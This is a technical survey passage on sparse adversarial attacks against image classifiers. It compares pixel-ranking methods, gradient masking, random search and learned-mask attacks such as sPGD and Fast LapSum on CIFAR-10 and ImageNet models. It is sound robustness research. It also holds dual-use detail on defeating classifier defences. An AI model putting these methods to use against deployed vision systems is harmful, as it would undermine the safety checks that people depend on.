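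*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports a kurtosis of 11 to 31 on the CIFAR-10 models and 250 to 410 on three robust convolutional ImageNet models. The kurtosis was 128 on a robust ImageNet transformer and 55 on the undefended ResNet-50. For scale, if a small group of pixels shared one high score and all the others shared one low score, a kurtosis of 410 would require the high-scoring group to contain only about 120 of the 50,126 pixels.

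This affects even attacks that choose pixels at random but favour higher scores. If the chance of choosing a pixel is proportional to e^(z/2), where z is its rescaled score, the attack effectively chooses among about two equally likely pixels on the three convolutional models, and among roughly 500 to 740 on CIFAR-10.

The steepest slopes are likely to be the least reliable. Suppose every pixel can lower the margin by about 0.01, but 50 of them have a very steep slope for the first hundredth of their range and are flat afterwards. Ranking by slope puts those 50 first even though they are no better than the others. Ranking more pixels gives such errors more chances to reach the top. On ImageNet, the pixels with the largest predicted effects also had the largest errors, which fits this explanation.

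Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, found the same extreme scores while comparing saliency methods on ImageNet. They considered judging each method by the share of its total score that fell inside a box around the object. Plain gradients ranked best on a ResNet-50 by this measure, but only because a few pixels with extreme scores dominated the sum, so they counted pixels instead of summing their scores.

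### Judging the pixels already changed

The drop score estimates how much a pixel in the support is currently lowering the margin. If the attack has changed channel c by v_c and the slope at the current image is g_c, the score is

κ = −Σ_c g_c v_c.

For example, suppose the attack has raised a grey pixel from 0.2 to 1 and the margin's slope with respect to that pixel is now −1.5. The drop score is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, which is the gradient's estimate of how much restoring the pixel would raise the margin. To free up part of its budget, the attack should restore the pixel with the lowest drop score.

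On the four robust ImageNet models, the drop score had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with the true effect of removing each pixel. The add score's correlation was only 0.06 to 0.12 at the same states. Under the same normal assumption, a correlation of 0.64 means the score orders two random pixels correctly about 73% of the time. Even on the undefended ImageNet model, where the add score was misleading, the drop score had a correlation of 0.43.

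A likely reason for this difference is that pixels in the support vary more in their true effects than candidates outside it. The error bound doesn't explain the difference, because removing a pixel can change its value as much as adding one. On the robust ImageNet ResNet-18, removing a random pixel from the support raised the margin by 0.051 on average, while adding a low-ranked pixel changed it by 0.003. An error of 0.02 can scramble the order of thousands of candidates whose effects are near zero, but it matters less among 50 pixels with substantial effects.

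The advantage is less consistent on CIFAR-10. Across the nine robust models, the drop score's rank correlation ranged from 0.07 to 0.44, and the drop score beat the add score on only five. On the two models trained against sparse attacks, the correlation was about −0.15, so selecting pixels by drop score tended to remove the wrong ones. On one of these models, strongly favoring pixels with low drop scores raised the margin by 0.438 per removed pixel, compared with 0.322 for random removal.

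On CIFAR-10, the drop score was more reliable on the models where the gradient-based sPGD beat random search. Its reliability was at least 0.36 on those five models and at most 0.25 on the seven where random search won. The rank correlation between this reliability and the gap between the two attacks was 0.94. With only 12 models, this doesn't show that the drop score causes the difference, but it suggests that the two attacks perform differently for reasons that the gradient measurements can detect.

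### When the gradient carries almost no information

The bound depends on the size of the add score relative to the curvature. In the extreme case, every pixel's add score is close to zero, so the ranking only sorts tiny numbers. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* equates this case with gradient masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on classifiers for voting data, defines masking more broadly as a white-box attack estimating the gradient incorrectly, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

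Masking hinders a sparse attack mainly by removing the ranking. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to 0 or 1 before classification. The slope is then zero almost everywhere, so every pixel has an add score of zero and the ranking gives no guidance. But changing a pixel from black to white survives the rounding and can still fool the model. An attack that tests pixels in random order would find such a change.

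Masking can also arise without a deliberate defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained models often assigned a probability of exactly 1 to one of two classes, and limits of floating-point arithmetic made the gradient zero. A similar problem made JSMA fail on distilled models when it used probabilities instead of raw scores.

According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), a landmark study by Athalye and colleagues identified three kinds of misleading gradients:

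- Shattered gradients, which are missing or incorrect, as in the rounding example.
- Stochastic gradients, which vary because the defence makes random changes, so the same image can produce a different ranking each time.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients, which become extremely small or large as they pass through the model.

#### Testing for masking

One way to test whether a gradient is useful is to replace it with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for a defence that compresses images before classification. The results were comparable, which suggests that the original gradient had contributed little and that gradient masking explained the apparent robustness. A pixel ranking can be tested the same way, by comparing it with a random order.

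RobustBench treats a black-box attack beating the white-box ones as a warning sign, and this can also point to masking. *Fluently Lying* (2026) describes this as the main sign of masking when the black-box attack comes from a surrogate. The checklist in *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) includes random sampling that finds adversarial examples.

The two CIFAR-10 models trained against sparse attacks show this sign. On one, random search reduced robust accuracy to 61.4%, while the better sPGD variant reduced it only to 80.5%. The negative correlations mean that high-ranked pixels tended to be worse than low-ranked ones, so the gradients aren't simply uninformative. The recommended colour was the best of the eight in only 11% and 13% of cases, about as often as a random guess.

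*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) found that training against sparse attacks produces a rougher loss landscape than training against other kinds of attack, even when the attack can change only one pixel. This may help explain why a high-ranked pixel can have little effect, but it is only indirect evidence because the result concerns the training loss rather than individual pixels in a trained model.

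A model can pass a standard gradient check and still have an unreliable pixel ranking. *DRIFT* (2025) compared gradients with measured changes over steps of 0.0001 to 0.01 in random directions and found close agreement. On a full-size ImageNet image, a step of 0.01 spread over all 150,528 colour values changes each by about 0.00003. The check is a reasonable way to look for masking, but it tests much smaller changes to each value than a sparse attack can make, which can be as large as 1. The misleading pixel p from the start of this section would pass the same check.

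### Evidence from research on explanations

Explainability researchers have also tested whether gradients find influential pixels. Ancona and colleagues set random groups of pixels to zero and compared the change in the output with the sum of those pixels' scores. One score multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, which gives a first-order estimate of how much the output changes when that pixel is set to zero.

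This score worked well on some small digit classifiers. On Inception V3, a larger ImageNet model, all the gradient-based methods that Ancona and colleagues tested were poor at predicting even whether a pixel supported or opposed the class. They consider slopes suited to adversarial attacks, but they meant attacks that make minimal changes. Sparse attacks can make larger changes, such as setting a pixel to zero, so the poor results on Inception V3 are relevant to them.

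Schulz and colleagues ran the same test on an ImageNet ResNet-50. When they masked individual pixels, every method's correlation was below 0.1. When they masked 8×8-pixel tiles, the correlations rose to about 0.3. In a separate test that removed tiles in order of importance, a saliency map scored 0.287, compared with 0 for a random order and 0.573 for the best method. Gradients may therefore be better at finding important regions than at choosing individual pixels within them.

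Removing pixels to test an explanation creates unnatural images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that replacing pixels with a fixed value can distort the results. The model may be reacting to the replacement instead of the missing information, which makes it harder to judge the explanation. An attack, however, benefits from any reaction that lowers the margin.

One way around the problem is to train new models on the altered images. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, kept either the pixels with the steepest slopes or those with the shallowest, set the rest to zero, and measured how accurately a new model classified the images. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the low-ranked pixels were more informative whenever less than 40% of the image remained. For adversarially trained models,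 the high-ranked pixels were more informative.

This second result doesn't necessarily contradict the weak add scores on robust ImageNet models, because the two experiments measured different things. Shah and colleagues measured how much information the pixels contain about the class, not how far changing one pixel would move the margin. They also kept at least 5% of each image, or about 2,500 pixels at full ImageNet size. A ranking can identify the right area of an image without identifying the best 50 pixels in it.

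Shah and colleagues built a dataset in which they knew which pixels mattered. Each image contained a handwritten digit, which determined the class, and a meaningless pattern of lines, one above the other in random order. In standard models, the gradients were large on both the digit and the pattern. Yet setting the entire pattern to zero left the prediction unchanged on almost every image. Many pixels with large gradients therefore had no effect on the prediction.

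One possible explanation is that the gradient also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients of standard models highlighted only the digit. The gradients of adversarially trained models did so even when the digit's position varied.

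## When a fixed list stops making progress

An attack reaches a plateau when none of the changes it can still try would lower the loss, although using other pixels or colours would. Two comparisons suggest that attacks with fixed lists plateau at poor solutions, but in both, the attacks also differ in other ways that could explain the results.

### Searching only the top half of the list

Wang and colleagues compared GreedyPixel with a version that may change only the 50% of pixels with the highest saliency. They called this version GreedyFool*, after the attack that inspired its selection rule, but it tests every candidate colour at each pixel, as GreedyPixel does. Over many iterations, GreedyFool* levelled off at a higher loss than GreedyPixel, which they attribute to how it selects pixels.

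The number of pixels could explain the gap just as well. If the margin is linear and the change to each pixel is bounded, each pixel can lower the margin in proportion to its saliency score, and leaving it out loses that reduction. If the scores fall evenly to zero down the list, the top half holds 75% of the total score. An attack restricted to those pixels would therefore lose a quarter of the possible reduction, even with a perfect ranking.

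Wang and colleagues did not include a control search limited to a random half of the pixels. In the same example, a random half would hold about 50% of the total. If GreedyFool* had ended at a much lower loss than this control, the ranking would have been helping. If the two had ended at the same loss, the plateau would have come from the number of pixels alone. Wang and colleagues did include a random order over all the pixels, which lowered the loss more slowly than the ranked orders, but this tests the order in which pixels are visited, not the choice of which half to keep. They also write that the searches had an identical pixel-selection budget, but don't explain how this fits with a rule that excludes half the pixels from one of them.

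The attack succeeds once the margin is negative, so leveling off at a higher margin matters only if that margin is above zero. Attacks using a fixed list of the top-ranked half of the pixels still fooled about 98% of CIFAR-10 images under the 4/255 bound.

The result is also weak evidence about Dong and colleagues' original GreedyFool, which re-ranks the pixels at every step and has no top-half rule.

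### Cutting the list to the pixel budget

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested a much shorter list. It gave GreedyPixel the target's own gradients, which removes any error from a surrogate, and cut the list to the first k pixels. It compared this version with Sparse-RS, the random search of Croce and colleagues, which picks pixels at random but can replace them later. Each attack ran for 10,000 iterations or queries. The table shows robust accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

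| Models | Pixel budget | GreedyPixel, cut list | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 5 | 61.1% | 6.8% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 10 | 36.8% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 robust | 20 | 48.2% to 69.4% | 5.8% to 18.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 trained against sparse attacks | 20 | 73.5% and 83.3% | 35.2% and 61.4% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 50 | 42.2% | 5.3% |
| ImageNet, 4 robust | 50 | 19.0% to 58.6% | 6.5% to 40.3% |

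Sparse-RS was stronger on every model, usually by a wide margin, most likely because the cut version of GreedyPixel can never swap a bad pixel for a better one. The acceptance rule doesn't explain the difference, because both attacks keep a change only if the measured loss improves. The choice of colours doesn't either, because GreedyPixel tests all eight extreme colours at each pixel while Sparse-RS gives each new pixel a single random one.

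However, the original GreedyPixel has no pixel budget, and cutting its list to the top 20 pixels is a harsh way to add one. If all eight colours fail at one of those pixels, it still counts towards the 20. The attack could instead have continued down the list until it had changed 20 pixels. GreedyPixel's gradient-magnitude ranking is also less suitable than the add score for changes this large.

An attack restricted to a frozen set of pixels also cannot make use of a long run. One pass over 20 pixels takes 160 queries, so 10,000 queries allow 62 passes. Once a full pass changes nothing, the attack is stuck, while Sparse-RS can keep trying new pixels until its last query. But Sparse-RS did not need a long run on undefended models. With 50 pixels on an ImageNet ResNet-50, Croce and colleagues report a median of 150 queries, fewer than the 400 needed for a single pass over 50 pixels.

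Being able to change the support isn't enough by itself. PGD₀, the projected gradient attack, can choose new pixels at every step, but the cut list still beat it on three of the five ImageNet models. PGD₀ uses only the gradient to judge which replacements are good.

#### Earlier evidence from ImageNet

Croce and colleagues had already tested two attacks that rank pixels and never revise their choices. They adapted JSMA to use one gradient instead of one per class. The white-box version changes the pixel with the largest gradient magnitude, recomputes the gradient at the new image and repeats until it uses up its pixel budget. With a budget of 50 pixels, an undefended VGG network misclassified 42.6% of images under this attack and 98.2% under Sparse-RS. For a ResNet-50, the figures were 39.6% and 95.8%.

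These percentages include images that the models misclassified before any attack. Judging by the success rates that Croce and colleagues report separately, that was more than a fifth of the images, so the adapted JSMA added less than 20 percentage points. The attack never removes a pixel and never checks the loss before keeping a change. Recomputing the ranking 50 times did not make up for these two weaknesses, and the result doesn't show which mattered more.

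The black-box version estimates the gradient at the original image and changes the top k pixels at once. Raising its budget from 50 to 150 pixels increased its success rate on VGG from 33.5% to 58.8%. Sparse-RS reached 97.6% with 50 pixels. The estimated gradients were probably very noisy, so some of this gap comes from a poor list rather than from never revising it.

CornerSearch ranks pixels by their measured effects rather than by gradients, which makes it a useful comparison. After its sweep of the whole image, it uses up to 200,000 more queries to look for an effective combination. With 50 pixels, the ResNet-50 misclassified 72.0% of images under CornerSearch, well below the figure for Sparse-RS, which used at most 10,000 queries. Croce and colleagues ran CornerSearch on only 100 images, and its designers meant it to minimise the number of changed pixels. Even so, accurately measuring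 the effects of single pixels on the original image was not enough to match a search that could keep revising its set of pixels.

### Why replacement can make up for a poor ranking

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses a simple model to show how much an attack gains by replacing pixels. In the model, an image has 1,024 pixels. Changing any one of 50 helpful pixels lowers the margin by the same amount, and changing the others has no effect. The attack can select up to 20 pixels at a time, and it succeeds once 10 of the selected pixels are helpful.

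If the ranking carries no information, a frozen list of 20 pixels contains about one helpful pixel on average. The chance that it contains at least 10 is below

C(20, 10) × (50/1024)¹⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸,

where C(20, 10) is the number of ways to choose 10 pixels out of 20. Extra queries don't improve these odds, because the set stays the same. For the list to succeed, half of its pixels must be helpful, although only 4.9% of the image's pixels are. The ranking would have to be about ten times better than chance.

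Now suppose the attack swaps one random pixel in the support for a random pixel outside it and keeps the swap only if the margin falls. With j helpful pixels in the support, a swap improves the margin if it removes an unhelpful pixel and adds a helpful one. The probability of this is

p_j = (20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1004.

The first improvement takes about 20 attempts on average, and the tenth takes about 45. Adding up the ten waiting times gives

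1/p₀ + 1/p₁ + … + 1/p₉ ≈ 300.

So about 300 random swaps do what a frozen list with an uninformative ranking would almost never do. The example favours random search by assuming that every pixel already has its best colour, which a real search would also have to find. Random search still has the advantage that a wrongly chosen pixel wastes a few queries instead of permanently taking a place in the support.

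### Does one pass reach a local optimum?

After one full pass through the list, changing a single pixel may still lower the loss, because a later change can make an earlier choice wrong. Wang and colleagues claim that the pass ends at a coordinate-wise local minimum, where no change to a single pixel can lower the loss any further. This would be true of a linear margin, where changing one pixel doesn't affect the best colour of another.

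Take three grey pixels, a, b and c. Let each be 0 when unchanged and +1 or −1 when the attack has raised or lowered it by the full size bound. The margin is

m = 1 − 0.5a − 0.4b − 0.4c + 0.3ab + 0.3ac.

The starting slopes rank a first, with b and c tied behind it. GreedyPixel raises a, b and c in turn, which lowers the margin to 0.5, then 0.4, then 0.3. The result of this first pass isn't a local minimum, because with b and c raised, lowering a gives a smaller margin than raising it. Switching a to −1 on the second pass brings the margin down to 0.1.

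Only a complete pass with no accepted changes proves that the attack has reached a coordinate-wise minimum. The image stays the same during such a pass, so every failed test applies to the final image. In the example, this happens on the third pass. GreedyPixel always reaches such a pass with enough queries, because every accepted change lowers the margin and there are only finitely many combinations of candidate colours.

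The usual limit of 20,000 queries leaves room for such a pass on CIFAR-10, but not on a full-size ImageNet image.

The proof also covers only the eight extreme colours. GreedyPixel never tests whether to return a changed pixel to its original colour. If the margin is linear in each colour value, one of the extremes is always at least as good as the original, so skipping this test does not raise the final loss. But it also means GreedyPixel cannot restore a pixel that has become useless, which would make room for another pixel under a pixel budget.

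#### How close the result is to the best possible

Wang and colleagues also say that repeated passes often come close to the global optimum. Some of their results under the 4/255 bound fit this claim. On the three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, GreedyPixel with the target's gradients came within 0.4 percentage points of AutoAttack's success rates. AutoAttack is a strong attack, although it can also miss adversarial examples.

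The results are less reassuring when each pixel can change completely. GreedyPixel, using a surrogate's ranking, still failed on 15.4% of images when it attacked one of these models, a WideResNet-28-10. It had no size bound, no pixel budget and 20,000 queries, which was enough to change every pixel. Sparse-RS could change only 20 pixels, but it failed on 5.8% and 13.5% of images on two versions of this network from the same training study. The two experiments may have used different images, and GreedyPixel may still have been improving when its queries ran out. But GreedyPixel was also free to use any solution that changes 20 pixels, so it probably missed some.

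On another of the three models, XCiT-S12, GreedyPixel failed on 6.8% of images, while Sparse-RS with 20 pixels failed on 16.3%. The extra pixels therefore made up for the weaker search on one model but apparently not on the other.

### A pair of pixels that refreshing cannot find

An attack can reach a true coordinate-wise minimum and still be far from the best solution. Take four pixels that start at 0 and can rise to 1, with a budget of two and the margin

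m = 1 − 3ab − 0.4c − 0.4d.

Raising a and b together lowers the margin to −2, so the attack could easily succeed. But the margin's slope in a is −3b, which is zero while b is 0, and its slope in b is zero while a is 0. So the ranking puts c and d first. Changing both uses up the budget and leaves the margin at 0.2, so the attack fails.

Recomputing the ranking doesn't help. After the attack changes c, the slopes of a and b are still zero, so d comes next. Both slopes stay zero until the attack changes a or b, but pixels with zero slope rank last. Scoring pixels in pairs, as JSMA does, also fails because the slopes of a and b add up to zero.

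A larger budget doesn't help GreedyPixel either. With c and d at 1, raising a alone leaves the margin at 0.2. GreedyPixel accepts only improvements, so it rejects this change and then the same change to b. Every later pass rejects both again, although changing all four pixels would lower the margin to −2.8. Accepting changes that leave the margin unchanged would solve this case, but not one where raising a alone increased the margin slightly.

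Real networks can contain this kind of interaction. A ReLU unit that computes max(0, a + b − 1) outputs 1 if both pixels are white and 0 if either is black, like the product ab. Its slopes with respect to a and b are zero at the starting image, where both pixels are black.

Replacing pixels one at a time doesn't find the pair either. Swapping c for a raises the margin from 0.2 to 0.6, so an attack that accepts only improvements rejects that swap and would have to swap both pixels at once. Sparse-RS exchanges several pixels at a time early in a run, but on a CIFAR-10 image there are 521,731 pairs outside a support of two pixels, so it is unlikely to draw the right pair.

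Starting from a different image is more promising. Sparse-RS begins with k random pixels already changed. With a budget of 20 on CIFAR-10, there is about a 4% chance that a or b is among them. If a is included and has the right colour, adding b lowers the margin by 3. The Carlini-Wagner attack could also find the pair, because its first round can change the whole image.

### How strongly pixels interact in practice

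In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the effect of swapping two pixels was close to the sum of the separate effects of adding one and removing the other. The correlation between the swap effect and this sum was 0.95 on the undefended CIFAR-10 model and 0.98 to 1.00 on the other 16 models. A linear relationship with the sum therefore accounts for about 90% of the variation in swap effects on the first model and at least 96% on the rest.

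This suggests that strong interactions between pixels were not the main problem for the images tested. A fixed list can fail more simply than in the pair example, because it starts with the wrong pixels and the attack never replaces them. Weak interactions would also explain why random search does so well. When pixels' effects are nearly additive, an attack can improve its support one pixel at a time using only measured losses.

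The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, though, because the effect of the removed pixel appears on both sides of the comparison. Suppose the effects of removals have a standard deviation of 0.05, while additions and interactions each have one of 0.01, and all three vary independently. The correlation is then

√((0.05² + 0.01²) / (0.05² + 0.01² + 0.01²)) ≈ 0.98,

even though the interactions are as large as the effects of the added pixels. This is a particular concern on the robust ImageNet models, where removing a pixel typically had a much larger effect than adding one.

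The test also cannot detect two unused pixels that work only together. In the four-pixel example, start with c and d changed. Adding a has no effect, removing c raises the margin by 0.4, and doing both raises it by 0.4. The separate effects add up to the combined effect for every swap, so the test would show perfect additivity but miss that changing a and b together makes the model misclassify.

Finding such a pair requires adding two pixels at once. A CIFAR-10 image with 20 changed pixels has 503,506 pairs of unused pixels, and each pair has 64 combinations of extreme colours, so testing them all takes about 32 million evaluations for one image. A random sample would show whether such pairs are common but could easily miss rare ones.

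## Learning the pixel scores during the attack

An attack can store a score for every pixel and adjust it at each step, so the ranking is based on the whole run rather than a single gradient. Attacks with access to the model adjust the scores with gradients, while black-box attacks can use the results of earlier queries.

### How Sparse-PGD learns a ranking

Zhong and Liu's attack, Sparse-PGD or sPGD, stores a score s_i and a planned colour change v_i for every pixel, including those it isn't currently changing. The k pixels with the highest scores form the support. Scores and planned changes both start at random values, so the first ranking owes nothing to a saliency map. Each iteration then works as follows:

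1. Apply the planned changes of the k selected pixels, and compute the loss and its gradient. The loss rises as the model becomes less confident in the true class.
2. Move the planned colour values by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, without leaving the permitted range.
3. Move the scores along their own gradient.
4. Select the k highest-scoring pixels again, and stop if the new image fools the model.
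5. If the support has stayed the same for three iterations in a row, redraw all the scores at random.

If h_c is the slope of the loss in colour channel c of pixel i, the gradient for that pixel's score is

σ′(s_i) × Σ_c h_c v_c.

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and σ′ is its slope. The sum estimates, to first order, how much the planned change raises the loss. It corresponds to the drop score for a pixel in the support, with the loss in place of the margin. For a pixel outside the support, it resembles the add score but uses the planned colour instead of the best one.

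The learned ranking therefore accumulates first-order predictions from many modified images, so it depends less on the original image than a fixed list does. The predictions can still be inaccurate for large changes.

Step 5 includes a redraw because small changes in the scores usually leave their order unchanged, so without it the attack can keep the same support for many iterations.

#### Projected and unprojected gradients

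sPGD has two versions, which differ in step 2. The projected version updates the planned colours of only the k selected pixels. The unprojected version updates the planned colours of every pixel.

Suppose a grey pixel outside the support has a value of 0.5 and a random planned change of −0.3, and the loss has a slope of +2 there. Brightening the pixel would raise the loss, but the planned change would darken it. The sum in the score's gradient is 2 × (−0.3) = −0.6, so the score falls. In the projected version, the planned change stays at −0.3, and the score keeps falling as long as the slope is positive. In the unprojected version with a step of 0.25, two updates bring the planned change to +0.2, and the score starts to rise.

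The drawback of the unprojected version is that it adjusts colours that have no effect on the current image. Zhong and Liu consider it better at exploring new pixels and the projected version better at improving the pixels already selected, so they run both in sparse-AutoAttack.

### Where Sparse-PGD fails

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran both versions and random search for 10,000 iterations each. The table shows robust accuracy. sAT and sTRADES are the two CIFAR-10 models that Zhong and Liu trained against sPGD.

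| Model | Pixel budget | sPGD, projected | sPGD, unprojected | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.4% | 75.0% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 84.0% | 80.5% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10, robust ResNet-18 | 20 | 6.3% | 5.8% | 10.9% |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 21.9% | 5.3% |
| ImageNet, robust transformer | 50 | 30.5% | 33.3% | 40.3% |

sPGD left 75% to 84% of images correctly classified on sAT and sTRADES, while random search left 35% to 61%. Zhong and Liu found almost the same gap on the full CIFAR-10 test set. sAT classified 84.5% of unmodified images correctly. The better version of sPGD reduced this to 75.3%, and random search reduced it to 36.2%.

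Training against sPGD didn't always produce such a large gap. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, when attacks could change 200 pixels, the trained model had a robust accuracy of 77.8% under sPGD and 61.4% under random search. On a traffic-sign model, when attacks could change 600 pixels, robust accuracy was 88.6% under projected sPGD and 88.4% under random search.

Zhong and Liu attribute the failures to gradient masking. They argue that the pixel budget causes it, because selecting the top k pixels can send an update in a very different direction from the gradient. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* blames the lack of an acceptance test. sPGD moves to every new image it computes, even if the loss has got worse, so misleading gradients can misdirect the whole run.

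Redrawing the scores is a poor way to deal with misleading gradients. In the earlier example with 50 helpful pixels, a set chosen without useful information had less than a 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ chance of succeeding. Trying 10,000 such sets raises the chance to at most 0.014%. A redraw also discards the scores of any helpful pixels the attack has found, whereas a search that keeps only improvements can build on them.

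sPGD is more useful when computation is limited. Zhong and Liu report that it beat random search by a large margin on most models with fewer than about 1,000 iterations. They could therefore use 20-iteration runs to generate training examples, while random search with 20 iterations was too weak. Equal iteration counts favour sPGD, though, because each of its iterations takes three times as much computation.

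sPGD needs gradients, so its cost is in computation rather than queries: 10,000 iterations take as much as 30,000 forward passes. A black-box attacker could run it on a surrogate and submit only the finished image. Zhong and Liu tried this with two undefended CIFAR-10 models and a budget of 20 pixels. Images built on a VGG11 fooled a ResNet-18 in 43.9% of cases with projected sPGD and 28.4% with random search.

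### Why a hard top-k choice has no useful derivative

To learn scores by gradient, an attack must know how a small change in a score would affect the loss. When the attack selects the top k pixels, a small change usually leaves the selection the same. If four pixels have scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3 and the attack may change two, it selects the first two. Raising the third score from −1 to 0 changes neither the selection nor the image, so the loss stays the same. Once the third score passes 1, the third pixel abruptly replaces the second. The derivative of the loss with respect to a score is therefore zero everywhere except at a tie, where it doesn't exist.

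sPGD avoids the problem by leaving the selection step out of the gradient calculation and using σ′ instead. This gives every score a slope, but it treats each pixel separately. If all four pixels would help the attack, all four scores rise, although only two pixels can be in the support. The third pixel can still overtake the second by rising faster.

The factor σ′ is also largest for scores near zero, wherever the cut-off between selected and unselected pixels is. With 20 of 1,024 pixels selected, the cut-off lies above almost all the scores, so pixels with no prospect of being selected can receive larger updates than pixels near the cut-off.

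#### A soft mask with a fixed total

Antczak, Książek and colleagues (2026), in *Fast LapSum*, compute gradients through a soft version of the selection that takes the budget into account. Each pixel has a share w_i between 0 and 1, and the shares always add up to k:

w_i = F((r_i − b)/t), with Σ_i w_i = k.

Here r_i is the pixel's score, b is a common threshold, and t is a temperature that controls how gradual the selection is. F rises from 0 to 1, with F(u) = ½e^u for u ≤ 0 and F(u) = 1 − ½e^(−u) for u > 0. A pixel exactly at the threshold has a share of ½. As t approaches zero, the shares approach 1 for the top k pixels and 0 for the rest.

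If one score rises, the threshold must rise too, because the total has to stay at k. That lowers the shares of the other pixels. Let g_i be the slope of the margin with respect to pixel i's share, and let

f_i = e^(−|r_i − b|/t) / (2t).

The slope of the margin with respect to the score is then

f_i × (g_i − ḡ), where ḡ = Σ_j f_j g_j / Σ_j f_j.

A score therefore rises only if its pixel helps more than a weighted average of all the pixels. The factor f_i is largest at the threshold, so the pixels closest to entering or leaving the support have the most influence.

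For the four scores above, with t = 1, the threshold is 0 and the weighted average ḡ is about −0.51. The attack moves each score against its gradient to lower the margin.

| Pixel | Score | Share | Slope g | Gradient for the score | Score moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.98 | −1.0 | −0.012 | up |
| 2 | 1 | 0.82 | −0.2 | +0.056 | down |
| 3 | −1 | 0.18 | −0.8 | −0.054 | up |
| 4 | −3 | 0.02 | −0.1 | +0.010 | down |

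All four pixels lower the margin, but the second score falls because the third pixel would make better use of its place.

The soft mask alone would change every pixel slightly and exceed the pixel budget. The attack therefore uses the hard top-k mask in the forward pass, so the model receives an image with at most k changed pixels, and the derivative of the soft mask in the backward pass. This combination is called a straight-through estimator. It allows the attack to learn the pixel scores, but the gradient comes from a slightly different function from the one the attack evaluates. Lowering t from 1.0 to 0.05 during the run brings the two functions closer together.

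An earlier method, LapSum, defined this soft mask. It found the threshold by guessing repeatedly and adding up all the shares again for each guess. Fast LapSum uses a random sample of the scores to locate a narrow range around the threshold and sorts only the scores in that range. It then checks that the range contains the threshold and, if not, tries a wider one. For a million scores, this took 0.92 milliseconds, compared with 41 milliseconds for LapSum.

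### What the Fast LapSum attack achieved

Antczak and colleagues attacked two ImageNet classifiers, ConvNeXt-V2 Tiny and ResNet-50, using 1,000 validation images that both models classified correctly. Their attack learned the scores and replacement colours together, with at most 500 steps per run and three restarts. They checked success after rounding the colours to whole numbers from 0 to 255. The table shows attack success rates.

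| Model | Pixel budget | Fast LapSum | sPGD | PGD₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 Tiny | 10 | 11.9% | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Tiny | 100 | 78.6% | 47.0% | 20.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Tiny | 500 | 100% | 94.6% | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 24.5% | 15.5% | 4.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 92.6% | 66.3% | 48.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 500 | 100% | 98.2% | 91.8% |

Fast LapSum was strongest at every budget, and its largest lead over sPGD was at 100 pixels. It was also faster, averaging 1.26 seconds per run on ResNet-50 compared with 3.11 for sPGD, partly because runs stop as soon as they succeed.

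The 500-step limit probably accounts for much of Fast LapSum's lead. When *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gave projected sPGD 10,000 iterations and 100 pixels, an undefended ResNet-50 classified only 0.3% of images correctly. So Fast LapSum appears to find good pixels sooner, but there is little evidence that it would perform better in a longer run.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the soft mask, because Antczak and colleagues minimised the margin with the Adam optimiser, which adapts the size of each step, while sPGD takes fixed steps on a different loss. They also tuned the learning rate of the scores for each classifier on 100 separate images. Running sPGD with the same loss and optimiser would show how much the new gradient contributes.

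Neither classifier was trained against sparse attacks, so the experiment doesn't cover the models on which sPGD fails. Fast LapSum may well fail on those models too. Like sPGD, it follows its gradient without checking whether each step improved the loss, and a better derivative for the selection step cannot correct misleading gradients from the model itself.

#### Images with millions of pixels

Antczak and colleagues also attacked ten photographs of 2.35 to 2.99 million pixels at full resolution. They treated ConvNeXt-V2's original prediction as the correct label. None of the attacks succeeded with 500 pixels, 40% succeeded with 1,000, and 80% succeeded with 2,000. The original LapSum succeeded on the same images because it computes the same mask, but its runs took about twice as long.

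A 500-step run takes about as much computation as 1,500 forward passes, and three full runs take about as much as 4,500. Like sPGD, the attack needs the target's gradients.

### AutoAdversary, an earlier attempt

AutoAdversary, the 2022 attack by Li and colleagues, selects pixels with a neural network that takes the current perturbation as input and outputs a mask. A sigmoid function gives mask values between 0 and 1, and the attack gradually steepens the curve until nearly every value is 0 or 1. Starting with a very steep sigmoid would fix the selection before any training, which amounts to choosing pixels at random.

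AutoAdversary uses a loss penalty that grows as the mask selects more values, rather than a fixed pixel budget. The attack also bounds the size of each change and tries to make the classifier predict a chosen wrong class.

On an undefended CIFAR-10 model with a bound of 8/255, AutoAdversary succeeded on every image and changed an average of 320 colour values, or 10.4% of the total. GreedyFool changed 486, and the Carlini-Wagner attack changed 327, but the largest changes made by Carlini-Wagner were about twice the size of AutoAdversary's. When Li and colleagues selected 983 values at random, the attack succeeded on only 23.4% of images, so the learned selection mattered.

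Training a network for every image is slow. On CIFAR-10, AutoAdversary took 14.6 seconds per image and GreedyFool took 2.2. The relative gap was smaller on ImageNet, where AutoAdversary took 127 seconds and GreedyFool took 99. AutoAdversary's network for CIFAR-10 has 9.4 million weights, while sPGD and Fast LapSum learn one number per pixel directly.

### Learning from the outcomes of queries

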